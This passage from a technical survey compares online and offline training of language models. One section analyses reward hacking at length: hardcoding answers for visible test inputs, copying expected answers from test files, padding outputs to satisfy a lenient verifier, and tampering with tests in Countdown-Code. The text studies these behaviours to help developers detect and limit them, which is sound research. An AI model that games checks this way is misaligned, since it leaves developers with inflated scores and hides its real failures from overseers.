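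The researchers then tested whether the advantage would disappear when writing a summary was about as easy as judging one. With two-word summaries, which are hardly harder to write than to judge, online training gained about one percentage point at most. They also tried a reward that counts word overlap with a particular human summary, so that judging requires knowing the text the model is supposed to write. Online training gained nothing there. Unlike the word-overlap test, the two-word test is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors have no room to compound in two words, which could also explain the result.

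A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* doubts that recovery from mistakes can explain the benefit of online training, because a language model cannot delete what it has written. This objection is fair for short summaries, but a reasoning model can leave a wrong line in place and correct it further down, and the checker looks only at the final answer.

Reasoning problems also avoid this difficulty because the model doesn't learn the answer key from the stored solutions. When the model writes a new solution to the divisor problem, checking it against the correct answer, 24, provides new information that further training on the stored solutions could not.

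## What theory says about selecting solutions with a flawed reward

The theory of distribution shift assumes the reward is correct. A checker that passes bad solutions causes a separate problem, and simple arithmetic shows how large it can get.

In a programming version of the divisor problem, the model must write a function that counts the divisors of any whole number. The checker runs the function on two visible inputs, 360 and 12. Suppose 10% of the model's attempts are working functions, 2% are hacks that recognise the two inputs and return 24 and 6 without counting anything, and 88% fail.

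### The share of hacks among passing solutions

Twelve attempts in a hundred pass and two of those are hacks, so one in six of the solutions that rejection sampling keeps is a hack. On a harder task, where the model succeeds honestly only 1% of the time but still hacks 2% of the time, two of every three passing solutions are hacks. The checker is no worse on the harder task, but hacks make up a larger share of what passes because there are fewer honest solutions.

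Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the general formula. If an attempt is truly correct with probability $\alpha$, and any other attempt gets past the checker with probability $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{hack share}=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

In both tasks $\epsilon$ is about 0.02. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so searching longer on one problem doesn't change that problem's share. It does change which problems get into the dataset. Suppose developers have 1,000 tasks like the easier one, 1,000 like the harder one, and 1,000 that the model can't solve honestly but hacks 2% of the time. They keep one passing solution per task.

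| Attempts per task | Kept from tasks with 10% honest success | Kept from tasks with 1% | Kept from tasks with 0% | Hacks in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 30 | 20 | 35% |
| 4 | 400 | 115 | 78 | 37% |
| 16 | 871 | 386 | 276 | 44% |
| 64 | 1,000 | 858 | 726 | 57% |

By 64 attempts, the easier tasks already have their one solution, and most solutions the extra search adds are hacks. This depends on keeping only one solution per task. If developers keep everything that passes, the expected share of hacks stays at 35% however many attempts they draw, because the easier tasks keep adding solutions too. The share rises again if they use the extra attempts only on tasks the model hasn't passed yet, which is a natural choice.

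Needing many attempts to find a passing solution is also evidence that the problem is hard. In a pool split equally between the two solvable kinds of task, 27% of solutions that pass on the first attempt are hacks, compared with 43% of those that first pass on the sixteenth. Rao and colleagues prove that this probability always rises with the number of attempts needed, provided $\epsilon$ is the same for every problem.

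They also checked the pattern on real solutions. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, made up to eight attempts at each mathematics problem. The problems were sorted into three groups by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail, and three mathematicians read 100 passing solutions from each group. The mathematicians rejected 28% of the solutions where this took two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Many of the rejected solutions were probably lucky guesses or bad arguments, not deliberate tricks, but they enter the training data just as tricks would. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had found a similar trend, with faulty reasoning behind fewer than 5% of right answers at the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark and 30% at the hardest.

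It is less clear how much this harms the trained model. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of their reference answers with 0 and ran four rounds of DPO. With 16 attempts per problem, the model matched the false answer in 28.1% of samples, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. Yet the 16-attempt model finished with higher accuracy, 19.1% against 12.7%. They explain that two attempts left too few usable pairs to learn from, so in this case the shortage of data did more damage than the false matches.

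The hack share also limits the gain from sampling until a solution passes. On the easier task, no number of attempts raises the true success rate above five in six. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports earlier work that reached the same conclusion for unit tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that unit tests check code less thoroughly than a proof checker checks a proof.

### Filtering the same problem repeatedly

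If the model learns to imitate its passing solutions to the easier task perfectly, it will write an honest solution 83% of the time and a hack 17% of the time. All its new attempts will pass the filter, so there will still be five honest solutions to each hack. Hacks will be eight times as common as they were at the start, but their ratio to honest solutions will be the same, and more rounds won't change it.

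The ratio of honest solutions to hacks also stays the same when a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the result that Yao and colleagues used, in which the best policy multiplies each solution's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. All passing solutions, honest or hacked, have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. If that factor is 10 relative to failures, honest solutions rise from 10% to 48% and hacks from 2% to 9.6%.

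These figures are averages. If the dataset holds only one solution per problem and the model memorises it, the model will either always solve that problem legitimately or always hack the reward on it. For problems like the easier task, the memorised solution is a hack one time in six.

Across a set of problems, the share of passing solutions that are hacks can rise even if it stays constant on each problem. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts at each of two tasks. On the easier task 12 attempts pass, 2 of them hacks, and on the harder task 3 pass, 2 of them hacks, so the overall hack share is 4 in 15, or 27%. After perfect filtering, every attempt at both tasks passes, and the overall share rises to 42% because the harder task now contributes half of the passing solutions instead of a fifth. A rising hack rate in a training log is therefore weak evidence that training favours hacks.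 Li and colleagues calculated that this effect alone would raise the hack rate in their experiment by about 6 percentage points, and they measured hacking problem by problem to avoid it.

### Policy gradient and the more common behaviour

Exact policy-gradient training, the idealised form of REINFORCE, does change the ratio, because it drifts towards whichever passing behaviour is already more common. Suppose the model has a separate softmax distribution for each problem (one adjustable number per behaviour, converted into probabilities). For two passing behaviours with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and an overall pass rate $J$,

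$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-J)$$

On the easier task, honest solutions start at 10% and dishonest ones at 2%, and the right-hand side is +0.07, which favours the honest solutions. On the harder task, honest solutions start at only 1%, dishonest ones again start at 2%, and the right-hand side is −0.01.

If we treat all failures as one behaviour and follow the equation until the model passes 99% of the time, hacks make up less than 1% of passing solutions on the easier task and 98% on the harder one. Filtering would have left them at 17% and 67%. Policy gradient therefore leaves a smaller share of hacks than filtering when honest solutions start out more common than hacks, and a larger share when they start out less common.

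*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) confirmed the effect for GRPO in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where training concentrated on whichever output was most likely at the start. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes the same tendency in language models. Both papers study correct solutions crowding each other out, but the same algebra applies to a hack, because training uses only the fact that it passed.

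### Hacks that work on every problem

Real language models use one set of weights for all problems, so what a model learns on one task affects the others. Hardcoding 24 as the output for 360 helps on a single task. Opening the test file and copying the expected answers helps on all of them, and each success makes the model more likely to use that trick everywhere. An honest method for counting divisors doesn't help much with sorting a list. Some honest habits, such as testing edge cases, also carry over, so the difference is one of degree.

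Suppose one round of training raises the rate of honest success on new tasks from 10% to 15%, and the rate of a general-purpose hack from 2% to 8%. Hacks then rise from 17% to 35% of passing solutions, and the next round of filtering starts from that higher share.

Li and colleagues tested this on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a model with about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers kept the checker's error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the average was 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 shared one, though the ten runs in the shared case ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference was much larger with GRPO on sampled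 answers, where the share of wrong answers fell by 10 points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. When each problem had its own copy of the network, sharing a wrong answer no longer had an effect.

The hack later declines because a wrong answer scores below the group's average wherever the checker rejects it. Training then makes the model less likely to give that answer, even on the one problem where the checker accepts it. Roughly, a hack grows if the fraction of problems where it works, weighted by how often the model tries it on each, exceeds the current pass rate. A hack that works on 30% of problems could spread when the pass rate is 12% and shrink once it reaches 50%. This is only one of several effects in the network, and larger learning rates reversed the result for the one-problem hacks. Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis for large language models.

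If they are right, counting a checker's errors is a poor way to decide what to fix. In a further experiment, they removed either a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem or the same number of scattered errors. Removing the shared answer left true accuracy higher than removing the scattered errors did, by 8 points at a small learning rate and 38 points at a larger one. The proxy reward was at least 0.973 in both cases, so monitoring it would not have revealed the difference. A KL penalty did not solve the problem, because it pulls the model back towards its original ratio of hacks to honest answers. Where training had been suppressing hacks, a strong penalty cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

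### Best-of-n and its KL bound

There is a limit to how far a single round of selection can move a model. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's solutions that score no higher than a given one. Picking the best of $n$ makes that solution $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected solutions, which comes to

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

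For $n=16$, the formula gives about 1.8 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had used it as an equality. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound another way. The bound is nearly exact when all scores differ and no solution is likely to turn up twice. With a pass/fail score it can be far too high, because once one attempt has passed, further attempts change nothing. Best-of-16 moves the model by 1.48 nats on the easier task and 0.70 on the harder one. With unlimited attempts, the easier task would reach only $\ln(1/0.12)$, or 2.1 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

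The factor $nu^{n-1}$ is never larger than $n$, so best-of-16 makes a solution at most 16 times as likely. A hack with a one-in-a-million probability stays below 16 in a million. Even if the reward scored the 2% hack above every honest solution, one round would raise its probability only to 28%.

The bound does not depend on whether the model moves towards honest solutions or hacks, and it covers only one round. If the model imitates the selected solutions perfectly and the developers then select again, two rounds of best-of-16 amount to best-of-256, and the top-scoring hack reaches 99%. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk for image generators. When the reference model follows the learner too closely, small permitted steps add up to a large drift and more reward hacking, so the method also penalizes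 distance from the original model.

### Learned rewards and overoptimization

A pass/fail checker gives a hack and an honest solution the same score, whereas a learned reward model gives nearly every solution a different score, partly because of error. Suppose true quality and error are independent and vary by the same amount. The best-scoring of 16 solutions then scores about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above average, with half of that margin coming from quality and half from error.

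In this simple case, more search still helps, but less than it seems to. More search lowers quality if a rare kind of solution is worthless but gets a very high score. If one solution in a thousand is of this kind, best-of-16 returns one 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time.

Tree search makes such a selection at every step. Its partial solutions also become less like those the scorer was trained on, where the scores are least reliable. Because a learned scorer gives partial credit, the search can move step by step towards a wrong solution that the scorer rates highly. A flawed test suite that only reports pass or fail gives no such guidance, so the search finds wrong solutions that pass only as often as the model happens to generate them. An exact checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, never accepts a wrong solution, so longer search can only add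 correct ones.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided beam search with plain repeated sampling on two 7-billion-parameter models. They counted the problems for which at least one solution reached the right answer. On grade-school problems, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead when each method returned one solution, but about 5 points behind when each returned 32. On competition problems, it ended nearly 30 points behind. They also examined search guided by a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. In 77% to 89% of its failures, the search had found partial solutions that could have succeeded but discarded them all. The experiment is evidence that a scorer can discard good solutions, but it doesn't measure how many bad ones the scorer accepts,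 a problem DeepSeek's researchers reported with process reward models.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published the classic study of how bad solutions get through, which measured what they called overoptimization. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label the data for smaller proxy models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts that, as optimization against the proxy continued, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off and fell.

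Aouad and colleagues add the amount of data to this law. If the proxy learned from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers and the policy may move $K$ nats, they prove under simplified assumptions that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, moving further from the starting model cannot help, and collecting more comparisons moves that point out only slowly. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. They also selected and reweighted stored answers and did not train a policy, which leaves open whether the same law holds for a full training run.

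The kind of error a reward makes matters more than how often it is wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to name the facts behind decisions to allow or block a request. The rules covered only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could compute the right reasons exactly. When the reward was based on these exact reasons, the model's true score rose from 0.731 to 0.871. They then tried a reward that checked only whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its list, naming eight facts where three mattered. Its score on this reward reached 0.940, but its true score fell to 0.667.

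Random errors only weakened the learning signal, and errors that left the ranking of answers intact did no harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, also separates random errors from systematic ones. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the kind of failure before training, but not how much damage it would do. They did this mainly by testing how often a reward gave the worse of two answers the higher score.

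### Which route is more exposed

A fixed dataset limits how far exploitation can go. A model that reproduces its data perfectly will hack the problems in the dataset at the same rate as the data. Very rare exploits will usually be missing from the data. For example, 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks make 160,000 attempts, which probably don't include a one-in-a-million hack. The limit is looser on new problems, where a general-purpose hack may generalize better than the honest solutions in the same dataset.

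Developers can also inspect a stored dataset before training on it. If they remove nine in ten hacks from the example tasks, the share of hacks drops from 17% to 2% on the easier task and from 67% to 17% on the harder one. Finding nine in ten is optimistic. In the group where Rao and colleagues' mathematicians rejected 49% of passing solutions, two language models acting as judges rejected only 24% and 13%. Any hacks the inspection misses stay in the data for every pass of training. Rescoring the stored solutions with a better checker takes little effort, but it doesn't undo what a model has already learned from them.

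An online run has no such limit. Over ten million attempts, a one-in-a-million hack turns up about ten times even if training does nothing to encourage it. GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, so the hack soon becomes more common. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested both imitation and reinforcement learning on *Countdown-Code* (2026), a number puzzle in which the model can tamper with its own tests, using example solutions of which 10% were hacks. Under reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, the model quickly learned to exploit it, while imitation led to little hacking but also little gain in accuracy.

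Online training can correct a hack in a way that a stored set of passing solutions cannot, because developers can repair the reward while the model is still producing the hack. Suppose 60% of the model's solutions are honest and 30% are hacks when developers add hidden tests. Each hack now fails and has an advantage of about −1.2, so training actively removes it.

The repair has to come early, though. If hacks have reduced honest solutions to 1% of samples, then after the fix about 85% of groups of 16 samples contain only failures and provide no training signal. Somebody also has to notice the problem, and the proxy score won't reveal it. For learned rewards, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization but helps less each time.

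Expert iteration lets developers inspect each round's solutions and fix the checker before the next round. But if they miss a hack, the model starts the next round using it more often. On the easier task, it starts with the hack in 17% of attempts instead of 2%.

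## Experiments on how recent the training data must be

Each update moves a model a little further from the version that wrote its stored solutions, but theory doesn't predict how many updates it takes for this to reduce accuracy. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in several runs. They copied the current weights to the generating model after every update, every 10 updates, every 100 updates or, in the offline run, never.

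The researchers took their problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and kept about 261,000 with checkable answers. Each DPO pair matched a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. The table gives percent accuracy on Math500 (500 competition problems), held-out NuminaMath problems, and AMC23 (a set of contest questions).

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
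| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, fully online | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, fully online | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO achieves a little over half of online DPO's gain, and refreshing the generating model every 100 updates is enough to get the rest. The ranking of the refreshed runs means little, because their Math500 scores are within two points of each other and the standard errors are a little over one point. Those errors reflect the sampling of test answers, not the variation between training runs.

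The gap was larger on ordinary chat requests. The model answered 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, a reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer and corrects for length. With GPT-4o as the judge, the starting model won 32.0% of comparisons. Offline DPO raised this to 39.4%, DPO with weights refreshed every ten updates to 61.1%, fully online DPO to 62.8% and GRPO to 59.1%. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, with the same judge, offline DPO scored 38.2, a refresh every ten updates 43.0, every five 49.8, and every update 50.4. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, all three refreshed runs scored within about a point of each other, so it isn't clear that the difference between five and ten updates is real. A refresh every 100 updates, which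 had worked well in mathematics, was too unstable to use.

All the DPO runs on a task use the same starting model, prompts and loss. In every run, the model writes its own solutions and the training data includes the failed ones, so neither a stronger teacher nor the use of failed attempts can explain the gap between offline and online DPO.

Two other things change along with recency. The first is how often the model trains on the same answers. The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 updates, and 32 updates made a full pass through the prompts, so in a full-length offline run the model would train on the same answers about 47 times, while an online run gets new answers on every pass. This probably matters less in the mathematics runs, which had a far larger pool of problems. The second is the reference model in the DPO loss, which the researchers sometimes refreshed together with the generating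 model. When they left the reference fixed in online mathematics training, the model's answers could become almost empty, and its validation score fell.

Refreshing the reference model can have a large effect of its own. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models with a loss that compares solutions to the same problem after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.58 when the reference was periodically updated to match the current model, and 32.96 when it stayed fixed.

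They explain this with a result about exact optimization, which the divisor problem can illustrate. With a penalty of strength 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a passing solution by $e\approx2.7$, which raises the pass rate from 19% to 39%, and training stops there. Running the process five times, with the reference reset to the latest model before each run, multiplies the original odds by $e^5\approx148$ and raises the pass rate to 97%. DPO's loss has no such stopping point when a checker supplies the labels, so updating the reference may well have a smaller effect in that case. Still, some of the benefit that Lanchantin and colleagues measured could come from a fresher reference rather than fresher solutions.

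### GRPO with stale solutions

Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only in the fully online setting because they knew of no proof that its token ratios work when each solution has a single score. Later experiments have tested GRPO on solutions from earlier versions of the model, and it seems to tolerate less delay than DPO did.

*GAC* (2026) reports that accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks fell clearly when the solutions lagged 16 updates behind the model in training, and collapsed completely at 32. The paper's method, gradient alignment control, almost removed the loss at 16. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% with it, compared with 53.8% for GRPO with fresh solutions. Other methods designed for stale data scored four to five points lower. Zhang and Zhang trained the model for 8 to 128 updates on each set of solutions before generating the next. GRPO lost accuracy as the delay grew, but their method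 did not. Adding capped importance weights to GRPO helped at a delay of 128, but it still scored below their method.

Delay can also slow training without ruining it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that loosening the limit on a solution's age, measured in model updates, slows early progress. A solution ages while the model is writing it and while it waits in a queue for the trainer. Both delays have to be kept small, and doing so improved learning on six mathematics benchmarks without losing the speed gained by generating and training at the same time.

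These experiments suggest that the acceptable delay depends on the loss and its settings, because changing the loss alone restored most of the lost accuracy at a fixed delay. They don't establish that DPO tolerates a delay of 100 updates and GRPO fewer than 16, because they used different models and data. The number of updates is also a poor measure of how far a model has moved, since 100 updates at a small learning rate can change a model less than ten at a larger one.

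### Stored solutions from the model itself

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, dispute that reasoning models need on-policy data at all. Their method, OAPL, uses no importance weights or clipping. It gives every stored solution a target for how much more or less probable it should become, compared with the model that wrote it. For a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the loss on solution $i$ is

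$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}-(r_i-\hat V)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}e^{r_j/\beta}$$

For the divisor problem with $\beta=1$, $\hat V$ is about 0.28. Each of the three passing solutions should become 2.06 times as probable, and each of the thirteen failures 0.76 times. This satisfies the condition that Yao and colleagues derived for any pair of solutions, which here requires the probability of a passing solution relative to a failing one to rise by a factor of $e$. Once a solution reaches its target probability, its loss is zero and it stops affecting the model. A stored failure therefore can't go on changing the model indefinitely, as it can with REINFORCE.

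The mathematics experiment compared OAPL with GRPO for training Qwen3-4B-Thinking. With OAPL, the model that generated the training solutions was refreshed every 50 updates. GRPO used importance weights and solutions at most one update old. Averaged over three runs each, OAPL had higher accuracy on all three 2025 contest benchmarks, both with one attempt per problem and when one correct answer in five or ten attempts was enough. OAPL also learned stably with a refresh only every 100 updates. The reported scores are each run's best during training, which can favor a method whose scores fluctuate more, but OAPL's curves were steadier than GRPO's.

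GRPO's outputs became much less varied during training and OAPL's did not, which probably explains why OAPL kept its lead when the model could try a problem many times. Ritter and colleagues attribute OAPL's variety partly to its rare refreshes, which would be an advantage of stale data. But OAPL and GRPO differ in their loss as well as in how old their solutions are, so OAPL might have done as well or better with fresh solutions.

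For programming, the researchers increased the delay to about 400 updates. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote eight solutions to every problem in a public training set. The researchers dropped the problems it never solved and trained it for one pass on the rest. The improved model then wrote new solutions to 4,000 of the problems, and they trained it for four more passes on those. On 279 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other developers had trained from the same starting model with a version of GRPO. Its training used about 200,000 generated solutions, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder.

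Some of the details favour OAPL. Ritter and colleagues tested the model after each of the last four passes and reported the best result. They also couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with a lower one. DeepCoder limited its early solutions to half the length, but counting each of those as half a solution still gives a total of about 580,000 solutions. The threefold reduction in solutions is therefore plausible, but it comes from comparing two complete training recipes. All of OAPL's solutions came from the model itself, with one refresh in the middle, so OAPL is a very slow form of expert iteration that also learns from failures.

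Lu and colleagues did not refresh their training data at all. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 666,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it offline on answers it had generated itself. Accuracy rose by five points on the 2024 AIME, but only from 84.2% to 85.6% on the 2025 contest. Each contest has 30 problems, so the gains amount to about one and a half problems in 2024 and less than half a problem in 2025, averaged over 32 attempts.

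The average answer also grew longer after training, from about 22,500 to 30,600 tokens on the 2024 problems and from about 26,000 to 39,800 on the 2025 ones. Accuracy improved most clearly among answers of more than 32,000 tokens. Lu and colleagues argue that mismatch does little harm here because the model was already strong and this stage changes only a small part of it. The argument is credible for a run of 800 updates, or about three and a half passes through the stored answers, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen over thousands of updates.

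In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of training for much longer, and it failed. They used the loss from Lu and colleagues, which rewards correct solutions, penalizes incorrect ones, and scales each reward or penalty by the solution's average probability per token. Correct and incorrect solutions have many steps in common. A solution to the divisor problem that answers 6 may begin with the same factorization, 2³ × 3² × 5, as one that answers 24. Penalizing the first solution makes the factorization less probable, which also lowers the probability of the second. In their runs, the probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions fell together, and accuracy dropped sharply at around 14,000 updates.

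The loss gives a failed solution a smaller push once its probability has fallen, but by then the common steps have lost probability too. Oh and colleagues reduce the push earlier by estimating where the model is heading. They take the change in its scores for each possible next token since the start of training, extend it further in the same direction, and use the resulting probabilities as weights. For example, suppose a token has only one alternative, and its probability has fallen from 0.8 at the start to 0.7 now. Extending the change by twice its size so far gives a predicted probability of 0.44, which shrinks the push on a failed solution made of such tokens.

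They also checked the prediction. The KL divergence between the model at 5,000 updates and the same model at 20,000 updates was 12.69 with ordinary offline training, compared with 0.67 for the extended model.

They collected eight solutions to each problem in a standard mathematics training set, and did this only once. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 38.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.3% after training with the loss from Lu and colleagues, 47.9% with DPO and 51.8% with the new weighting. Gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, which scored 49.4% with the new weighting and 47.4% with the older loss. Most offline methods hardly improved on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's starting score of 29.6%, and the new weighting raised it to 30.9%.

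Most of the benefit comes from how the method weights incorrect solutions. Applying the new weights only to these gave 47.9%, while applying them only to correct solutions made the model collapse to 18.6%. Adding a KL penalty to the older loss gave 48.4%, so keeping the model near its starting point helps but does not replace the early brake.

Offline DPO scored five points below online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' Math500 results. Oh and colleagues gained about as much by changing the offline loss, though on a different model. The gap between offline and online training may therefore partly reflect how little work had gone into offline losses for reasoning. Zhang and Zhang also found differences between losses when they trained on a fixed pool of solutions. Their method beat GRPO on Math500 at every checkpoint from 160 updates onward.

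Oh and colleagues also compared their method with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, on two graphics processors. Their method reached 73% on Math500 in about three hours, including an hour to generate the data, whereas DAPO needed about 17 hours for a similar score. This is a strong result for developers with little hardware, but it does not show which method would score higher with unlimited time, or whether adding fresh solutions would improve the new method further.

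### Stored solutions from people and other models

Some offline datasets contain no output from the model being trained. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, May 2026) applied policy-gradient losses to CodeNet, a collection of programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Each group of four programs for a problem included at least one that passed the problem's tests and at least one that failed. Passing programs received a reward of 1, while failing programs received between −0.1 for a wrong output and −1 for code that did not compile.

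A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder improved on APPS+, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| Policy gradient with GRPO's advantage | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.7 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize the hardest level, where accuracy rose by 88%, but only from 1.4% to 2.7%. The policy gradient did not improve results on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks that the model already did fairly well on.

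The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved more with methods closer to imitation. It solved almost none of the APPS+ problems, and a policy gradient with GRPO's advantage barely changed that. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score on introductory problems from 0.03% to 1.94%. Another version of the policy gradient reached 1.67% by turning every advantage into a positive weight, so that the model imitated all the programs but imitated good ones more strongly. A plausible reason is that a model that can't yet write working programs gains more from seeing them than from learning which of two unfamiliar programs is better.

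These runs took less than 30 hours on one processor for the larger model. They show that a model can learn something useful by policy gradient from programs by unknown authors, even when the probability of each program under its source is unknown. They don't show how much recency matters, because none of them trained the model online or on its own stored programs.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compared six offline losses on the same solutions. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on them. Three of the losses were supervised fine-tuning on all the solutions, fine-tuning on only the correct ones, and fine-tuning with solutions weighted by reward. The researchers compared the directions in which the losses moved the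 weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity among these three was about 0.97 or higher. The similarity to them was about 0.74 for an offline version of GRPO and near 0 for DPO.

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Nikolich and colleagues conclude that most offline reinforcement learning for reasoning is "SFT in disguise". This is well supported for losses that only filter or weight a teacher's solutions. It is less convincing for offline training in general, because DPO is also offline and was the exception in their own results.

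The accuracy results also need to be interpreted with caution. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems, the model scored 94.0% before any training. Its score fell to 87.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 87.3% after offline GRPO, but was 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after online GRPO. None of the methods meaningfully improved accuracy on this benchmark. DPO also used a learning rate ten times smaller and about 1,800 pairs, compared with some 75,000 solutions for the other offline losses, so it may have had less opportunity to lower accuracy. On the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, DPO scored 30.0% in the first set of runs and 13.3% in a later set, a difference of five problems.

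Online GRPO moved the weights in a direction almost unrelated to supervised fine-tuning, with a similarity of 0.025. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training twice with the same loss but different random seeds gave a similarity of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate, even though the two models behaved alike. Nikolich and colleagues credit on-policy sampling for the low similarity, but their online run used solutions that were both more recent and generated by the model itself instead of the teacher. The drop in accuracy below the starting model may therefore have more to do with where the solutions came from than with how old they were.

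A small result from Oh and colleagues agrees with this. They repeated their training on a public set of preference pairs that their model had not written, and all three offline losses they tried did worse than on the original solutions. For example, DPO fell from 47.9% to 44.2%, and their own method fell from 51.8% to 47.3%. But the preferences in the public set were also between individual steps instead of whole solutions, so the source of the pairs may not be the only cause of the drop.

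### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Two research groups have studied whether on-policy data reduce it.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO, without a KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning on solutions from outside the model. Both methods were used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Because forgetting depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, the study trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could achieve between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As the language model improved on the new task, its scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning,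 most severely when the new task was mathematics.

Of the measurements tested, the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on the *new* task, best predicted how much a model forgets. The size of weight changes, changes in internal activations and several other candidates did worse. In a toy version, where a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones and might forget how to recognize clothing, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

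In the toy task, a network can label an image of a 4 as any even digit and be right, so there are many perfect solutions, and the researchers could calculate the one nearest to the starting network. Supervised training on labels from that solution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Neither dataset was on-policy, so fresh data seem to help by keeping the model close to where it started, and a fixed dataset can do the same if its solutions are close enough to the model's own.

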